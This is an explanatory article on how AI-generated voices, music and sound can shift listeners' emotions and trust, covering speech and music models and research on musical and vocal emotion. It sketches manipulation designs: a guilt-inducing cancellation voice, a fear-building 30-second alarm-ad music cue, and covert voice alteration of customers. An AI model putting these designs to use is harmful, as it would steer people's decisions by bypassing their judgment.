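# Emotional Manipulation through AI-Generated Voice, Music and Sound

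## Emotion, mood and the sound that AI systems produce

Emotional manipulation through AI-generated sound is the use of synthetic voices, music or background noise to steer people by changing how they feel. For example, a customer might ask a voice assistant to cancel a subscription and hear, "Your membership ends on Friday. You can still change your mind." In one version, the voice is level and brisk. In another, the pitch falls at the end of each sentence, as a disappointed person's voice does, and soft piano plays underneath. The transcripts are identical, but a customer who hears the second version may feel a little guilty and keep paying.

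An experiment with the same form as the example could test whether many customers would do so. In a same-words comparison, researchers keep the words constant and vary only the delivery, so any difference in what people feel or do comes from the delivery. Delivery here means everything in the audio except the words, including the voice's pitch and timing, its breathiness or roughness, and any music or background sound.

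A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to judge for themselves. The piano music under the cancellation notice plausibly qualifies and a lullaby does not, though explaining the difference takes a longer argument.

### Words for feelings

Psychologists use "affect" as the general term for feeling states. An emotion is brief and usually about something, as with fear of a dog or guilt over a broken promise. A mood lasts longer and often has no clear object, as when someone feels low all afternoon but not about anything in particular.

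To compare such states, researchers most often use two scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Drawn as the two axes of a plane, they give every feeling a rough position. The flat reading of the cancellation notice sits near the centre. Four other sounds that an AI product could easily make sit towards the corners:

| Sound | Valence | Arousal | Emotion a listener would probably name |
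|---|---|---|---|
| A bright voice confirms an order over a fast, major-key jingle | Pleasant | High | Excitement |
| An urgent whisper warns of a suspicious login | Unpleasant | High | Fear |
| A slow, sinking voice reads the cancellation notice over soft piano | Unpleasant | Low | Sadness |
| A gentle voice tells a bedtime story over quiet, slow strings | Pleasant | Low | Calm |

These placements are illustrative, and listeners differ. The plane also leaves out some differences between emotions. Anger and fear, for example, share a corner because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, but an angry customer and a frightened one may well do opposite things.

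The table's last column gives the perceived emotion, the one a listener recognises in the sound. This can differ from the felt emotion, the one the listener has. A person can hear that a piano piece is sad and remain cheerful, or find a salesman's enthusiasm irritating. The difference matters for evidence about manipulation, because asking study participants what a voice expresses measures only perceived emotion.

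The remaining term, prosody, means the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech, as distinct from its words. Prosody accounts for most of the difference between the two readings of the notice, and the piano accounts for the rest.

### Speech from a script

A text-to-speech system reads out text that has already been written. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the developer guide to its Gemini 3.8 speech models, describes how a developer sends a transcript, such as "Have a wonderful day!", picks a voice, and fills in a style field with a phrase like "cheerful and friendly". The model speaks the transcript verbatim and uses the style field to guide its delivery, without reading that phrase aloud.

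Spelling doesn't determine most of how a sentence sounds, so the model predicts the pitch and length of each syllable and where the pauses fall. It was trained on many recordings paired with their text, and learned from them which sound patterns tend to go with which words and descriptions. The style phrase shifts the prediction towards readings that resemble cheerful speech. A last stage turns the predicted pattern into a waveform, which has 24,000 samples per second in Google's default format.

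A developer can therefore convey emotion in several ways. The style field governs a whole turn of speech, and Google's examples include "whispered urgently" and "warm and enthusiastic". Tags inside the transcript add a sigh, a gasp or a laugh at an exact point. The developer can also choose among 30 featured voices, which Google labels with words such as Warm, Gentle, Breathy and Firm. The disappointed cancellation notice would need one short phrase in the style field and perhaps one sigh tag in the transcript.

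Speech generated with an empty style field still carries emotion, because the model has to give the sentence some melody and uses whatever the wording and training data make likely. A language model can also fill in the field by writing the script and stage directions together, in which case no human has decided that the voice should sound, for example, disappointed.

This kind of control has become easy to use. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) presented tags that let a speaker change expression mid-sentence. The same month, Google (2026) added that model to Vids, its video editor for office work, where a user can type "Read this like you're excited" and add pauses and sound effects in brackets.

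### Speech without a script

Early voice assistants used text-to-speech as the last of several steps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice ran three models in turn: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Information was lost between them. The transcript "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears, so the language model could not tell the difference.

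A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and produces speech without a separate text-to-speech stage. GPT-4o was an early example in a mass-market product. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a single neural network processed all its inputs and outputs, and the model responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation.

In the usual design, an encoder first cuts sound into very short slices and replaces each slice with numbers from a fixed list. These numbers are audio tokens, and they play the part that pieces of words play in a text model. The speech model takes the tokens of the conversation so far, along with any written instructions, and predicts the next token. It appends that token and predicts again. A decoder turns the growing sequence back into sound. If c stands for the context (the instructions and the conversation) and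 a₁, a₂, … aₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is

P(a₁, …, aₙ | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | a₁, c) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, c).

Each token represents a slice of sound, including its pitch and breath, so the model predicts words and prosody together and doesn't need a separate control for emotion. The odds of a warm or cold reply depend on c and on how training changed the model's probabilities.

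Emotion first enters an AI system's voice during training. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4o learned "speech nuances" from the audio and video in its training data. Later in training, the company used approved voices, created with voice actors, as examples of ideal answers. Emotion can also come from the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer writes before any conversation begins. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) tells developers that they can set an agent's tone, pace and conversational style there. A subscription business could ask for a voice that sounds sorry when customers cancel, and the customers would never see the instruction. Users can also ask for a particular tone.

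Some voice models choose their emotional tone moment by moment from what they hear, without anyone specifying it for the occasion. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) advertises that GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly while it resolves an issue, "empathetically when a user is frustrated", or upbeat when it confirms a success. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* describes a similar feature, "affective dialog", in which the model responds to the user's tone of voice as well as to the words. A voice may therefore sound sympathetic without anyone having decided that it should in that conversation, although a company trained the model to behave that way in general.

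GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, also controls when it speaks. Earlier systems waited for silence before they answered, and used a small program called a turn detector to guess when the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that the new system removes the turn detector from the audio path. GPT-Live is full-duplex, which means it can listen and speak at once, and it decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still speaking. Between people, such small noises signal attention and sympathy, though they barely show up in a transcript.

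GPT-Live also sends harder questions to a separate text model and relays the result, so the substance of an answer may come from one model and its tone from another.

Live translation is different because the emotion can come from a human speaker. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes translated speech that keeps the original speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, so a speaker who was pleading should still sound that way in translation.

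### Music from a description

The piano under the cancellation notice would probably have come from a source separate from the voice model. For copyright reasons, OpenAI built filters into GPT-4o's voice mode to detect and block output containing music, and in an early trial it told the model not to sing. A company that wants music under its assistant's voice can take a recording from a library or generate one with a text-to-music model, then mix it with the voice.

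Text-to-music models first convert a written description into numbers that represent its meaning. A generator then produces compressed audio that matches the description. Some generators predict audio tokens one after another, much as speech models do. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a piece of music is left. In both designs, a decoder expands the result into sound. The models learn to link a word like "melancholy" with slow, quiet, minor-key music by training on recordings paired with descriptions.

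Suno, one of the best-known companies in this field, released its v6 models in September 2026. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) says users can start from text, audio, images, video or just a feeling, and gives the example "Make a song that feels like midnight on a rooftop". Users can also have a gospel choir sing the chorus of a finished song without changing the rest. This lets anyone, including researchers and advertisers, easily compare the same lyrics in different emotional settings.

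Training data may shape the emotion in AI-generated music more than the prompt does. Bonifacic (2026), in *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, reported that the record companies Warner and BMG helped with the training. Most commercial recordings are the work of people who were trying to move an audience, so a model that imitates them well will also imitate the qualities meant to move people. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the training also used user preference data, which generally records which outputs people liked or kept. If people tend to keep the songs that move them, training on their choices will push the model towards moving songs without anyone at the company setting out to make listeners feel anything in particular.

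### What the products can do, and whether listeners can tell

By the end of 2026 these tools were very widely used. OpenAI reported that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, by voice chat or dictation. It charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, or three dollars for an hour of expressive conversation, plus the cost of the text model behind it. The model can also make and take phone calls. On December 2, Li and Crew (2026) announced Google's newest conversational model, which has more than 2,000 voices, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* that it responds over three times faster than before and is available in the Gemini app and in Search. Developers who can't find a suitable voice in Google's catalogue can describe one in a sentence or, with a real person's consent,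 copy that person's voice from a short recording. Suno makes its lightest model available to free users.

It is harder to say how well listeners can tell the results from human work, because the makers mostly publish scores for something else. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* reports blind tests on Voice Arena, a site where people compare synthetic voices and pick the one they prefer. In English, Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS scored 1087, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 scored 1068 and OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini-tts scored 940. If these are Elo ratings, as used in chess, a lead of d points means that the higher-rated voice wins a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. Listeners would then prefer Google's model to Cartesia's about 53% of the time and to OpenAI's about 70% of the time. Because the test compares synthetic voices only with each other, a listener could prefer one voice and still recognise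 both as synthetic within a second.

Google DeepMind's figures include one measure that comes closer to the question, "human-like variation". A voice scores lower if its expression from turn to turn is flatter or more erratic than a person's. ElevenLabs v3 scored 5.00 and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS 4.58, against 3.95 for the Gemini model of April 2026. Google's voices have evidently become more lifelike by this measure within a year, but the scores don't show how often listeners can tell them from human voices. There is even less evidence for music. Suno calls v6 "polished" but reports no listening test.

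Knowing that AI produced a sound may weaken its emotional effect less than people might expect. Cinema audiences know that no orchestra is in the room with the characters, but the strings still affect them. Background music probably affects a caller in much the same way whether a person or an AI system composed it. Believing that the source is human could matter more with a voice, since a customer who thinks that a real person is disappointed has somebody to feel guilty towards.

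Developers have worked on detecting AI-generated audio with software. Google marks the output of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with SynthID, a watermark that people cannot hear but software can detect, and in July 2026 OpenAI began adding it to supported GPT-Live audio. The watermark is of little use during a phone call, because the listener would have to record the voice and submit the file to a verification tool.

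## How music produces emotion in listeners

Most theories of emotion start from cognitive appraisal, a person's judgment that an event will help or harm something they care about. That judgment makes the person feel glad, angry or afraid. Appraisal could explain why a customer feels guilty when a voice sounds disappointed. It can't easily explain why quiet piano chords playing behind the voice would also affect the customer's emotions, because the chords don't help or harm anyone.

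In *Emotional responses to music* (2008), Juslin and Västfjäll proposed that music arouses emotion mainly through mechanisms that also produce emotion outside music. They described six: brain stem reflex, evaluative conditioning, contagion, visual imagery, episodic memory and musical expectancy. Juslin and colleagues later added rhythmic entrainment, and Juslin added aesthetic judgment in *From everyday emotions to aesthetic emotions* (2013). Researchers call the full list BRECVEMA, after the initials.

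The mechanisms differ in how much a composer, or an AI system, has to know about the listener. A cymbal crash startles nearly everyone, but evoking a couple's memories of their wedding with a song from it requires knowing which song was played.

| Mechanism | What in the music triggers it | Speed | Reliance on culture or biography | Could a generator aim at it without knowing the listener? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
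| Brain stem reflex | Sudden, loud, harsh or very fast sound | Under a second | Low | Yes |
| Contagion | Expression that resembles an emotional voice | Fast | Low | Yes, for basic emotions such as sadness |
| Musical expectancy | Notes or chords that break or delay a pattern | Several seconds | High (musical culture) | Yes, within a familiar style |
| Evaluative conditioning | Music that has often accompanied good or bad events | Fast | High (both) | Only through associations that many people share |
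| Episodic memory | A tune linked to an event in the listener's life | Slow | High (biography) | Rarely |
| Visual imagery | Slow, repetitive, predictable music | Slow | High (both) | Partly |
| Rhythmic entrainment | A strong, steady pulse | Gradual | Probably low | Yes, if the mechanism works at all |
| Aesthetic judgment | Beauty, novelty, skill | Continuous | High (personal taste) | Partly |

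Juslin and Västfjäll proposed the ratings for their six mechanisms as hypotheses for others to test. The entries for entrainment and aesthetic judgment are based on later descriptions, and the last column is inferred from the other columns. The speeds are especially rough. *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* notes that the 2008 article did not work out how the mechanisms unfold over time.

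### Reflexes, mimicry and rhythm

The brain stem handles the earliest stages of hearing, and it can raise a listener's arousal before they recognise what made a noise. Haydn used this reflex in his "Surprise" symphony, where a kettledrum stroke interrupts a very quiet passage. The reflex requires no musical education, and loud music speeds up even a fetus's heart. But the reflex produces only alertness, surprise or discomfort, so a designer who wants a more specific feeling has to combine it with something else.

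In emotional contagion, listeners come to feel the emotion that the music expresses. Juslin and Västfjäll suggest that part of the brain reacts to slow, quiet, falling notes as it would to a sad person's voice, and that the listener silently mimics the expression and comes to feel some of the sadness. Instruments can exaggerate the voice's emotional cues. A violin, for example, can be faster, louder and harsher than any angry speaker. In a 2006 brain-scanning study, Koelsch and colleagues found that listening to music without singing activated brain areas that prepare vocal sounds.

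If the reaction is as automatic as this account supposes, it would occur even in listeners who know that an AI system made the music. But the evidence is thin. Juslin and Västfjäll themselves called contagion in music speculative, and *The CODA Model*, a later review, cites several critics who find the mechanism too vague.

In rhythmic entrainment, a bodily rhythm such as the heartbeat is thought to gradually lock on to the beat of the music, and this bodily change then alters the listener's feelings. If this happens, it would be very useful to anyone who wanted to calm or excite people. Juslin, Harmat and colleagues tested the idea on 36 listeners in *Rhythmic Entrainment of Heart Rate as a Mechanism for Musical Emotion Induction*. They measured each person's heart rate, then played two minutes of strongly rhythmic ambient music at a tempo 3% or 30% above or below that rate.

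Heart rates rose by about 3% whatever the tempo. The effect was small (d = 0.203, or about a fifth of a standard deviation), and with the slowest music the rise could have been due to chance. For a listener whose heart beats 70 times a minute, the slowest music would have run at 49 beats a minute, while a 3% rise would have brought the heart rate to about 72. Slow music left people feeling no less aroused than fast music did. If the researchers had tested only the 3% faster tempo, they would have mistaken this general rise for entrainment, in which the heart synchronizes with the beat.

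There is more support for the body synchronizing with musical phrases than with a steady beat. King's College London's *Science paves way to perfect workout album* (2026) describes a study in which listeners' heart rate, blood pressure and breathing followed the arc-like shape of the phrases. Gradual rises and falls in loudness and tempo may therefore affect the body even if it doesn't synchronize with the beat.

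### Expectation, association and memory

Someone who grew up with Western music and hears the notes E and F sharp will probably expect G sharp, and may feel surprised or uneasy if another note comes instead. People learn these expectations by hearing a lot of music in one style. In a study that Juslin and Västfjäll review, five-year-olds did not object to badly wrong chords, but nine-year-olds laughed at them.

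Steinbeis, Koelsch and Sloboda (2006) measured how adults respond to unexpected chords, in an experiment that Juslin, Barradas and Eerola summarise in *From Sound to Significance* (2015). They made three versions of each of six Bach chorales, differing only in one chord, which was expected, unexpected or very unexpected. Felt tension, overall emotion and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, all increased as the chord became more unexpected.

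A music generator that works by prediction already estimates how probable each continuation is, and these estimates can be used to calculate how surprising it would be. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A chord with an even chance of coming next scores 1 bit, and a chord with a 1 in 64 chance scores 6 bits. An advertiser could in principle place a 6-bit chord just before the voice in an ad names a threat. The score would accurately reflect surprise only for listeners who had heard music much like the generator's training data.

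Evaluative conditioning also depends on past listening, specifically on what was happening when the person heard the music. Music that often accompanied happy occasions comes to make a person happy, even if they never noticed the connection and think the music is bad. Music can also pick up negative associations. Blair and Shimp (1992) found that participants who had first heard a piece of music in an unpleasant session later viewed a product presented with that music less favourably than people who had not been through the session. Such associations can last a long time.

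Many associations with music are personal, but some are shared across a culture. *Dynamic musical communication of core affect* suggests that the links between major keys and happiness and between minor keys and sadness may be among them. An AI music generator can use shared associations without information about the listener. A company can also create new associations by playing a tune whenever something pleasant happens in its app.

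Evoking emotion through episodic memory requires the most knowledge about the listener. A song brings back a particular event and the feeling that went with it, often producing nostalgia. In a 2007 study by Janata, Tomic and Rakowski, music that participants already knew evoked roughly 90% of the memories, so a newly composed tune is unlikely to evoke one. A system could improve its odds if it knew the listener's date of birth and country. People remember more from the ages of 15 to 25 than from the years just before or after, and older adults respond more strongly to songs that were popular in their youth. A generator that imitated the style of those years might produce some of the same effect.

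### Imagination and taste

Listeners have more control over the remaining mechanisms. In visual imagery, they picture something while the music plays, often a natural scene such as the sea or sky, and react to it much as they would if it were real. Slow, repetitive music encourages this, and a narrator could suggest what to imagine. But listeners can usually change or dismiss the image.

Aesthetic judgment requires attention as well. According to Juslin (2014), in *Music and Emotion*, it begins when listeners treat the music as art and judge it by criteria such as beauty and novelty, which each person weighs differently. They always end up liking or disliking the piece to some degree, but they feel an emotion such as admiration only if they find it extraordinarily good or bad. Background music on a customer-service call would seldom produce emotion this way.

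### A 30-second cue

Suppose that a company that sells burglar alarms wants music for a 30-second advertisement, and knows only that its audience grew up with Western music. It could ask a generator for this:

| Seconds | Tempo | Mode and harmony | Loudness | Mechanism and likely feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 60 beats a minute | D minor, with a solo cello descending slowly over simple chords | 50 decibels | Contagion: sadness |
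| 12–24 | 60 beats a minute | An A major chord holds for eight seconds and points back to D minor, but the music lands on E flat minor, a semitone too high | 50 decibels | Musical expectancy: unease |
| 24–30 | 120 beats a minute | The brass strike a dissonant chord without warning | 75 decibels | Brain stem reflex: surprise and high arousal |

People hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the last chord would sound five or six times as loud as the music before it. In pilot tests for their own experiments, Juslin, Barradas and Eerola found that a peak of 75 decibels was enough to produce a reliable reaction.

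The designer can remove each effect separately. A marimba playing the cello's melody would sound much less like a voice. If the A major chord resolves to D minor, listeners hear what they expected, and if the brass enter softly, they are unlikely to startle anyone. Juslin, Harmat and Eerola (2013) edited a single piece in this way for an experiment with 20 listeners, and it aroused the emotions they had predicted.

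In the follow-up, Juslin, Barradas and Eerola used existing music and 60 listeners in four groups. Each group heard a different set of five excerpts. One had a sudden loud event, one had a sad, voice-like melody on cello or violin, one was hard to predict, one was a tune that most Swedes know from ceremonies or the radio, and one was neutral. The researchers predicted that the first three would produce surprise, sadness and anxiety, respectively, and that the familiar tune would produce both happiness and nostalgia. They compared listeners' ratings of each feeling for the excerpt meant to produce it with their ratings of the same feeling for each of the other four. Of the 80 comparisons across the groups, 67 came out as predicted.

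The sad melodies also aroused nostalgia, and the unpredictable pieces also aroused some sadness. The alarm company could probably evoke roughly the emotions it wanted, along with others.

### Whether music causes emotion or only expresses it

Some philosophers and psychologists would object that listeners mostly recognise these emotions without feeling them. The philosopher Peter Kivy held that sad music expresses sadness but does not make people sad in the everyday way. Listeners have nothing to be sad about, though the beauty of a lament may thrill them.

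In a commentary on Juslin and Västfjäll's article, Vladimir Konečni, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that people can become sad while music plays but denied that the music is the direct cause. Someone who hears their late father's favourite song, for example, grieves for the father. Konečni argued that without memories, images and associations, music would have no effect on emotion. In his view, music can more directly produce a milder state that he called "being-moved". He also complained that much of the evidence came from young people's reports about pop music.

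There is some evidence that music affects emotion by evoking memories. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* describes an experiment with songs from participants' childhood, school and college years. Negative feelings fell when participants listened to part of a song, but also when they looked at the album cover, so the memories may have caused most of the drop.

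A company that plays the father's song, though, has a grieving customer whether the song itself or the memory it brings back causes the grief, so the distinction matters little for manipulation. It matters more whether people feel sadness, fear or guilt, or are only moved, because these states may affect a decision differently.

Ratings alone cannot settle whether music makes listeners feel emotion, since participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that are harder to fake. People write down numbers faster after happy music than after sad music, and they see more happiness in faces. *Beauty Is How You Feel Inside* cites an experiment in which music made people feel happy or sad and changed their skin conductance and facial muscle activity. Juslin, Barradas and Eerola had mixed results with the same measures. Their predictions about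 the smiling and frowning muscles each held in three of four experiments, but their prediction about skin conductance held in only one.

Chills, the shivers or goose bumps that music sometimes gives people, come with a faster heartbeat and higher skin conductance. They are not very common in the laboratory. Listeners in the same four experiments reported them for 14% of the excerpts overall, including 27% of those with a sudden loud event, 20% of those with a voice-like melody and 2% of the neutral ones, but these differences were not statistically reliable. *Thrills, chills, frissons, and skin orgasms* also cites a 1980 study by Avram Goldstein, in which a drug that blocks the body's opioids suppressed chills in three of ten participants.

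Brain imaging has shown that intense responses to music involve the release of dopamine in the reward system, as do responses to food, sex and drugs. This is good evidence that music can be intensely pleasurable, but Kivy and Konečni could both accept that. Other scans have found activity in regions that researchers associate with emotion, such as the amygdala. Juslin and Västfjäll admit that the regions vary between studies without a clear explanation, and blame experimenters who played "emotional music" without controlling how it produced emotion.

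There is therefore strong evidence that music arouses and pleases people, and weaker evidence, based more on self-reports, that it can make them sad or anxious. Still, Kivy's flat denial looks hard to maintain after experiments in which people's faces changed to match the feelings they reported.

### A scale for musical feelings

Another view is that music produces real feelings, but a distinctive selection of them. Marcel Zentner, Didier Grandjean and Klaus Scherer developed the Geneva Emotional Music Scale (GEMS) in 2008 to measure this selection. In the full version, listeners rate how strongly they felt each of 45 emotion terms. Researchers combine the answers into nine scores, which fall into three groups:

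- Sublimity: wonder, transcendence, tenderness, nostalgia and peacefulness
- Vitality: power and joyful activation
- Unease: tension and sadness

The GEMS can distinguish feelings that ratings of valence and arousal would not. Tenderness and peacefulness are both pleasant and fairly low in arousal, but a charity might want to evoke tenderness and a meditation app peacefulness. The GEMS lacks surprise, which is partly why Juslin, Barradas and Eerola wrote their own list of emotions. It also has no score for guilt, so anyone testing whether the piano under the cancellation notice makes listeners feel guilty would have to add a question.

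Juslin argues that none of these feelings is unique to music, since people also feel wonder, tenderness and nostalgia in many other situations. A scale for emotions evoked by music can still be useful if music produces some feelings more often than others.

### Differences between listeners and cultures

People can recognise some emotions in music from cultures they don't know. Putkinen (2025) describes this ability as about as universal as recognising emotion in faces and bodies. In the best-known test, Thomas Fritz and colleagues (2009) played Western piano pieces to Mafa people in northern Cameroon who had never heard Western music. The Mafa listeners identified happiness, sadness and fear more often than they would have by chance.

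That result concerns perceived emotion, and felt emotion may vary more. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians*, found that Tsimane' villagers in Bolivia with little exposure to Western music rated dissonant chords, in which certain notes clash roughly, as just as pleasant as consonant ones. Juslin and Västfjäll, by contrast, treated the dislike of dissonance as innate. A loud bang would probably startle these villagers as much as anyone, but the dissonance in the alarm company's last chord might add nothing to the effect on them.

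Listeners within one culture also differ, because they have different memories, tastes and habits of attention. Juslin, Barradas and Eerola cite estimates that music arouses an emotion on only about 55–65% of the occasions when people hear it in everyday life, and some people respond much more often than others.

### How strongly music changes mood

Psychologists often use music to put experiment participants in a good or bad mood. In *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures*, Westermann, Spies and colleagues (1996) pooled 250 effects from experiments with 11 methods of changing mood. Films and stories worked best for both good and bad moods. Bad moods were generally easier to induce than good ones, so a manipulator might find it easier to worsen a customer's mood than to improve it.

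*Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise*, a more recent meta-analysis, found that music made exercise feel more pleasant (g = 0.403, 95% confidence interval 0.317 to 0.489) and raised arousal by a similar amount (g = 0.391). Like d, g expresses a difference in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.4 means that the average person exercising with music feels better than about 66% of people exercising without it. The studies covered only exercise, so the effect on someone sitting still could be larger or smaller.

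Music can also fail to produce the intended emotion. *Tunes that move us* (2025) reports an experiment in which average mood was 4.46 in the baseline condition, 3.38 with major-key music and 2.91 with minor-key music. The minor-key music lowered mood more, as expected, but the supposedly happier major-key music lowered it too. A company that generated a cheerful track without testing it could easily make its customers feel worse.

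Juslin and Västfjäll estimate that when music does arouse an emotion, the feeling usually lasts 5 to 40 minutes. A customer who hears a 30-second musical cue and then talks to a sales agent could therefore still feel that emotion when the agent asks for a decision.

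## How tone of voice affects feeling and trust

A voice seems to belong to somebody, so its tone can affect a listener in more ways than background music can. A customer who hears the cancellation notice read in a disappointed voice may start to feel some of that sadness. They may also draw conclusions about the speaker, such as that this person cares about them or is telling the truth. The tone may also change how closely they follow the words. Any of these effects could keep the customer subscribed, so researchers could not distinguish them by counting cancellations alone.

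### The acoustic code for emotion

When actors read the same sentence angrily, sadly or tenderly, they change their voices in broadly similar ways. Juslin and Laukka, in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (2003), reviewed 104 studies of emotional speech and 41 of music performance. This is the pattern they found, slightly simplified:

| Emotion | Pitch | Pitch range | Rate | Loudness | Voice quality |
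|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | High | Wide | Fast | High | Sharp |
| Fear | High | Narrow | Fast | Low in mild fear, high in panic | Soft in mild fear, sharp in panic |
| Joy | High | Wide | Fast | Medium to high | Fairly sharp |
| Sadness | Low | Narrow | Slow | Low | Soft |
| Tenderness | Low | Narrow | Slow | Low | Soft |

A voice sounds sharp when much of its energy lies at high frequencies, and soft when little does.

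Much of this code follows from what emotions do to the body. An angry speaker's throat tightens, which shortens the vocal tract and strengthens the high frequencies. Higher air pressure from the lungs makes the voice louder and raises its pitch a little. A sad speaker's slacker muscles have roughly the opposite effects. In 1986 Klaus Scherer used this kind of reasoning to predict how eight features of the voice would change in four emotions. Juslin and Laukka compared his 32 predictions with later results, and 27 matched.

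Sadness and tenderness look identical in the table. The main difference seems to be that sad voices are less steady than tender ones, with small irregularities in pitch, loudness and timing. Listeners often confuse the two, so a company that wants a tender voice for its cancellation line could easily end up with one that customers hear as sad.

No single cue is reliable. People speak fast when they are happy and when they are angry, and some sad speakers don't slow down. Listeners therefore combine several cues, and experiments suggest that they do something close to adding them up:

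sadness heard ≈ w₁ × slowness + w₂ × quietness + w₃ × lowness of pitch + …

Each weight w is how much that cue counts. Because the cues add, a speaker who can't use one can exaggerate another, and a voice can sound sad without having every feature in the table. But the cues also overlap a good deal, which limits how much they can express. Listeners can tell sadness from anger, but they are much worse at finer distinctions, such as between disappointment and grief. The customer probably hears a sad voice and works out from the words that the sadness is disappointment about the membership.

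To compare studies that offered listeners different numbers of answers, Juslin and Laukka used an index called π, which converts each result to what it would be with only two. If listeners choose among k emotions and get a share P right, then

π = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2)).

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1, listeners averaged 0.90 for emotions in speech from their own culture, 0.84 for speech from another culture and 0.88 for music. With five emotions to choose from, these scores correspond to about 69%, 57% and 65% correct, compared with 20% for guessing.

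These scores measure perceived emotion, and most are based on actors' voices, which may exaggerate it. Listeners also usually picked from a short list of emotions. When researchers let them use their own words, accuracy fell slightly.

The lower score across cultures could mean that people elsewhere express emotions differently, or that listeners find emotion harder to hear in an unfamiliar language. *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* tries to separate these explanations. The researchers used software to make French and Japanese recordings sound happy, sad or afraid, with the same acoustic changes in both languages. Listeners still did better in their own language, so differences in expression can't be the whole explanation. A voice product that uses one "sad" setting worldwide would probably sound less clearly sad to people listening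 in a second language.

### Why the same cues work in music

Musicians mostly express emotion the same way speakers do. Juslin and Laukka collected 36 results on speaking rate in sad speech, and 30 showed slow speech. All 23 results on sad music showed a slow tempo. Fear is the main exception. Speakers raised their voices in half of the 22 results on loudness in fearful speech, but musicians never played fear loudly. Juslin and Laukka suggest that the music studies covered only mild fear, while the speech studies included panic.

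They explain the shared code by proposing that musicians imitate the sound of an emotional voice and that listeners catch the emotion, much as they would from a speaker.

However, slowness and quietness are not specific to voices. A tired animal also moves slowly and quietly, and listeners might connect slow music with low energy in general. A better test would use a cue that only a voice can produce, and *Even violins can cry* describes one. When people smile as they talk, their lips change the length and shape of the vocal tract, which shifts its resonant frequencies. The researchers imitated this shift with software. They also imitated vocal tremor, the wobble in an anxious person's voice, and roughness, and applied all three effects in the same way to speech and music.

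The effects changed the emotions that people heard in purely instrumental music much as they did in speech, even though an instrument such as a violin has no lips to smile with. This is good evidence that listeners hear music partly as they hear voices, though it again concerns the emotions they perceived, not the ones they felt.

### Catching a feeling from a voice

Juslin and Laukka cite an experiment by Roland Neumann and Fritz Strack (2000) that came close to isolating the effect of tone on listeners' own emotions. Participants heard the same dry philosophical text read in either a slightly happy or a slightly sad voice. Afterwards, their mood had shifted towards that of the voice, although the text gave them no reason to feel anything.

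In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested software they had built to make people's voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid as they talked. It raised the pitch slightly and brightened the sound for happiness, lowered the pitch and dulled the sound for sadness, and added a tremble for fear. According to Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 Japanese participants read a short story aloud while listening to themselves. They heard their normal voices for two minutes, and then the software gradually introduced the change without warning.

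The great majority of participants did not notice that their voices had been altered. The changes were audible, since other listeners recognised the altered voices as natural examples of the intended emotions. Participants who heard themselves sounding happy rated their mood as more positive after reading than before, and those who heard themselves sounding sad rated it as less positive. Skin conductance also changed. Since most participants didn't know about the alteration, they are very unlikely to have been trying to please the experimenter.

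The participants did not adjust their pitch to cancel out the change either. People apparently don't check their voices against an emotional target as they talk. Aucouturier and colleagues explain the change in mood by self-perception, meaning that people partly work out how they feel from the same signs they would use to judge somebody else. A person who hears herself sounding sad concludes, without putting it into words, that she must be a little sad.

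That explanation limits what the experiment implies about other voices. A customer who hears a sad voice on the phone can attribute the sadness to the speaker, but a person who hears her own sad voice has nobody else to attribute it to, so the effect could be stronger with one's own voice. The experiment is relevant to any headset or calling app that plays users' voices back to them, because the same software could run there unnoticed.

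*DAVID*, which presents a free program for altering voices in this way, proposes using it to study decisions. A participant would read two options aloud while the software made their voice sound happier for one and sadder for the other. The paper predicts that the participant would think less of the option read in the sadder voice. A company could run the same procedure on customers who read their choices aloud to a voice assistant.

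The listener's emotion doesn't have to match the speaker's. An angry voice may frighten people instead of angering them, and a sad voice may make them feel pity or guilt. Juslin and Laukka allow for such complementary reactions, at least with music. In the cancellation example, guilt would probably matter more than sadness, because it gives the customer a reason to stay that sadness alone may not.

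### Pitch patterns that sound honest

Listeners also use tone to judge whether to believe a speaker. This is harder to study than emotion, because an actor can sound cheerful on request but may not know how to sound trustworthy. *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, an experiment with an economic game, got around this by having speakers record cheerful and neutral versions of each phrase. The researchers expected the cheerful versions to sound more trustworthy too, and checked this with 24 raters. But such a study can't easily separate trustworthiness from cheerfulness.

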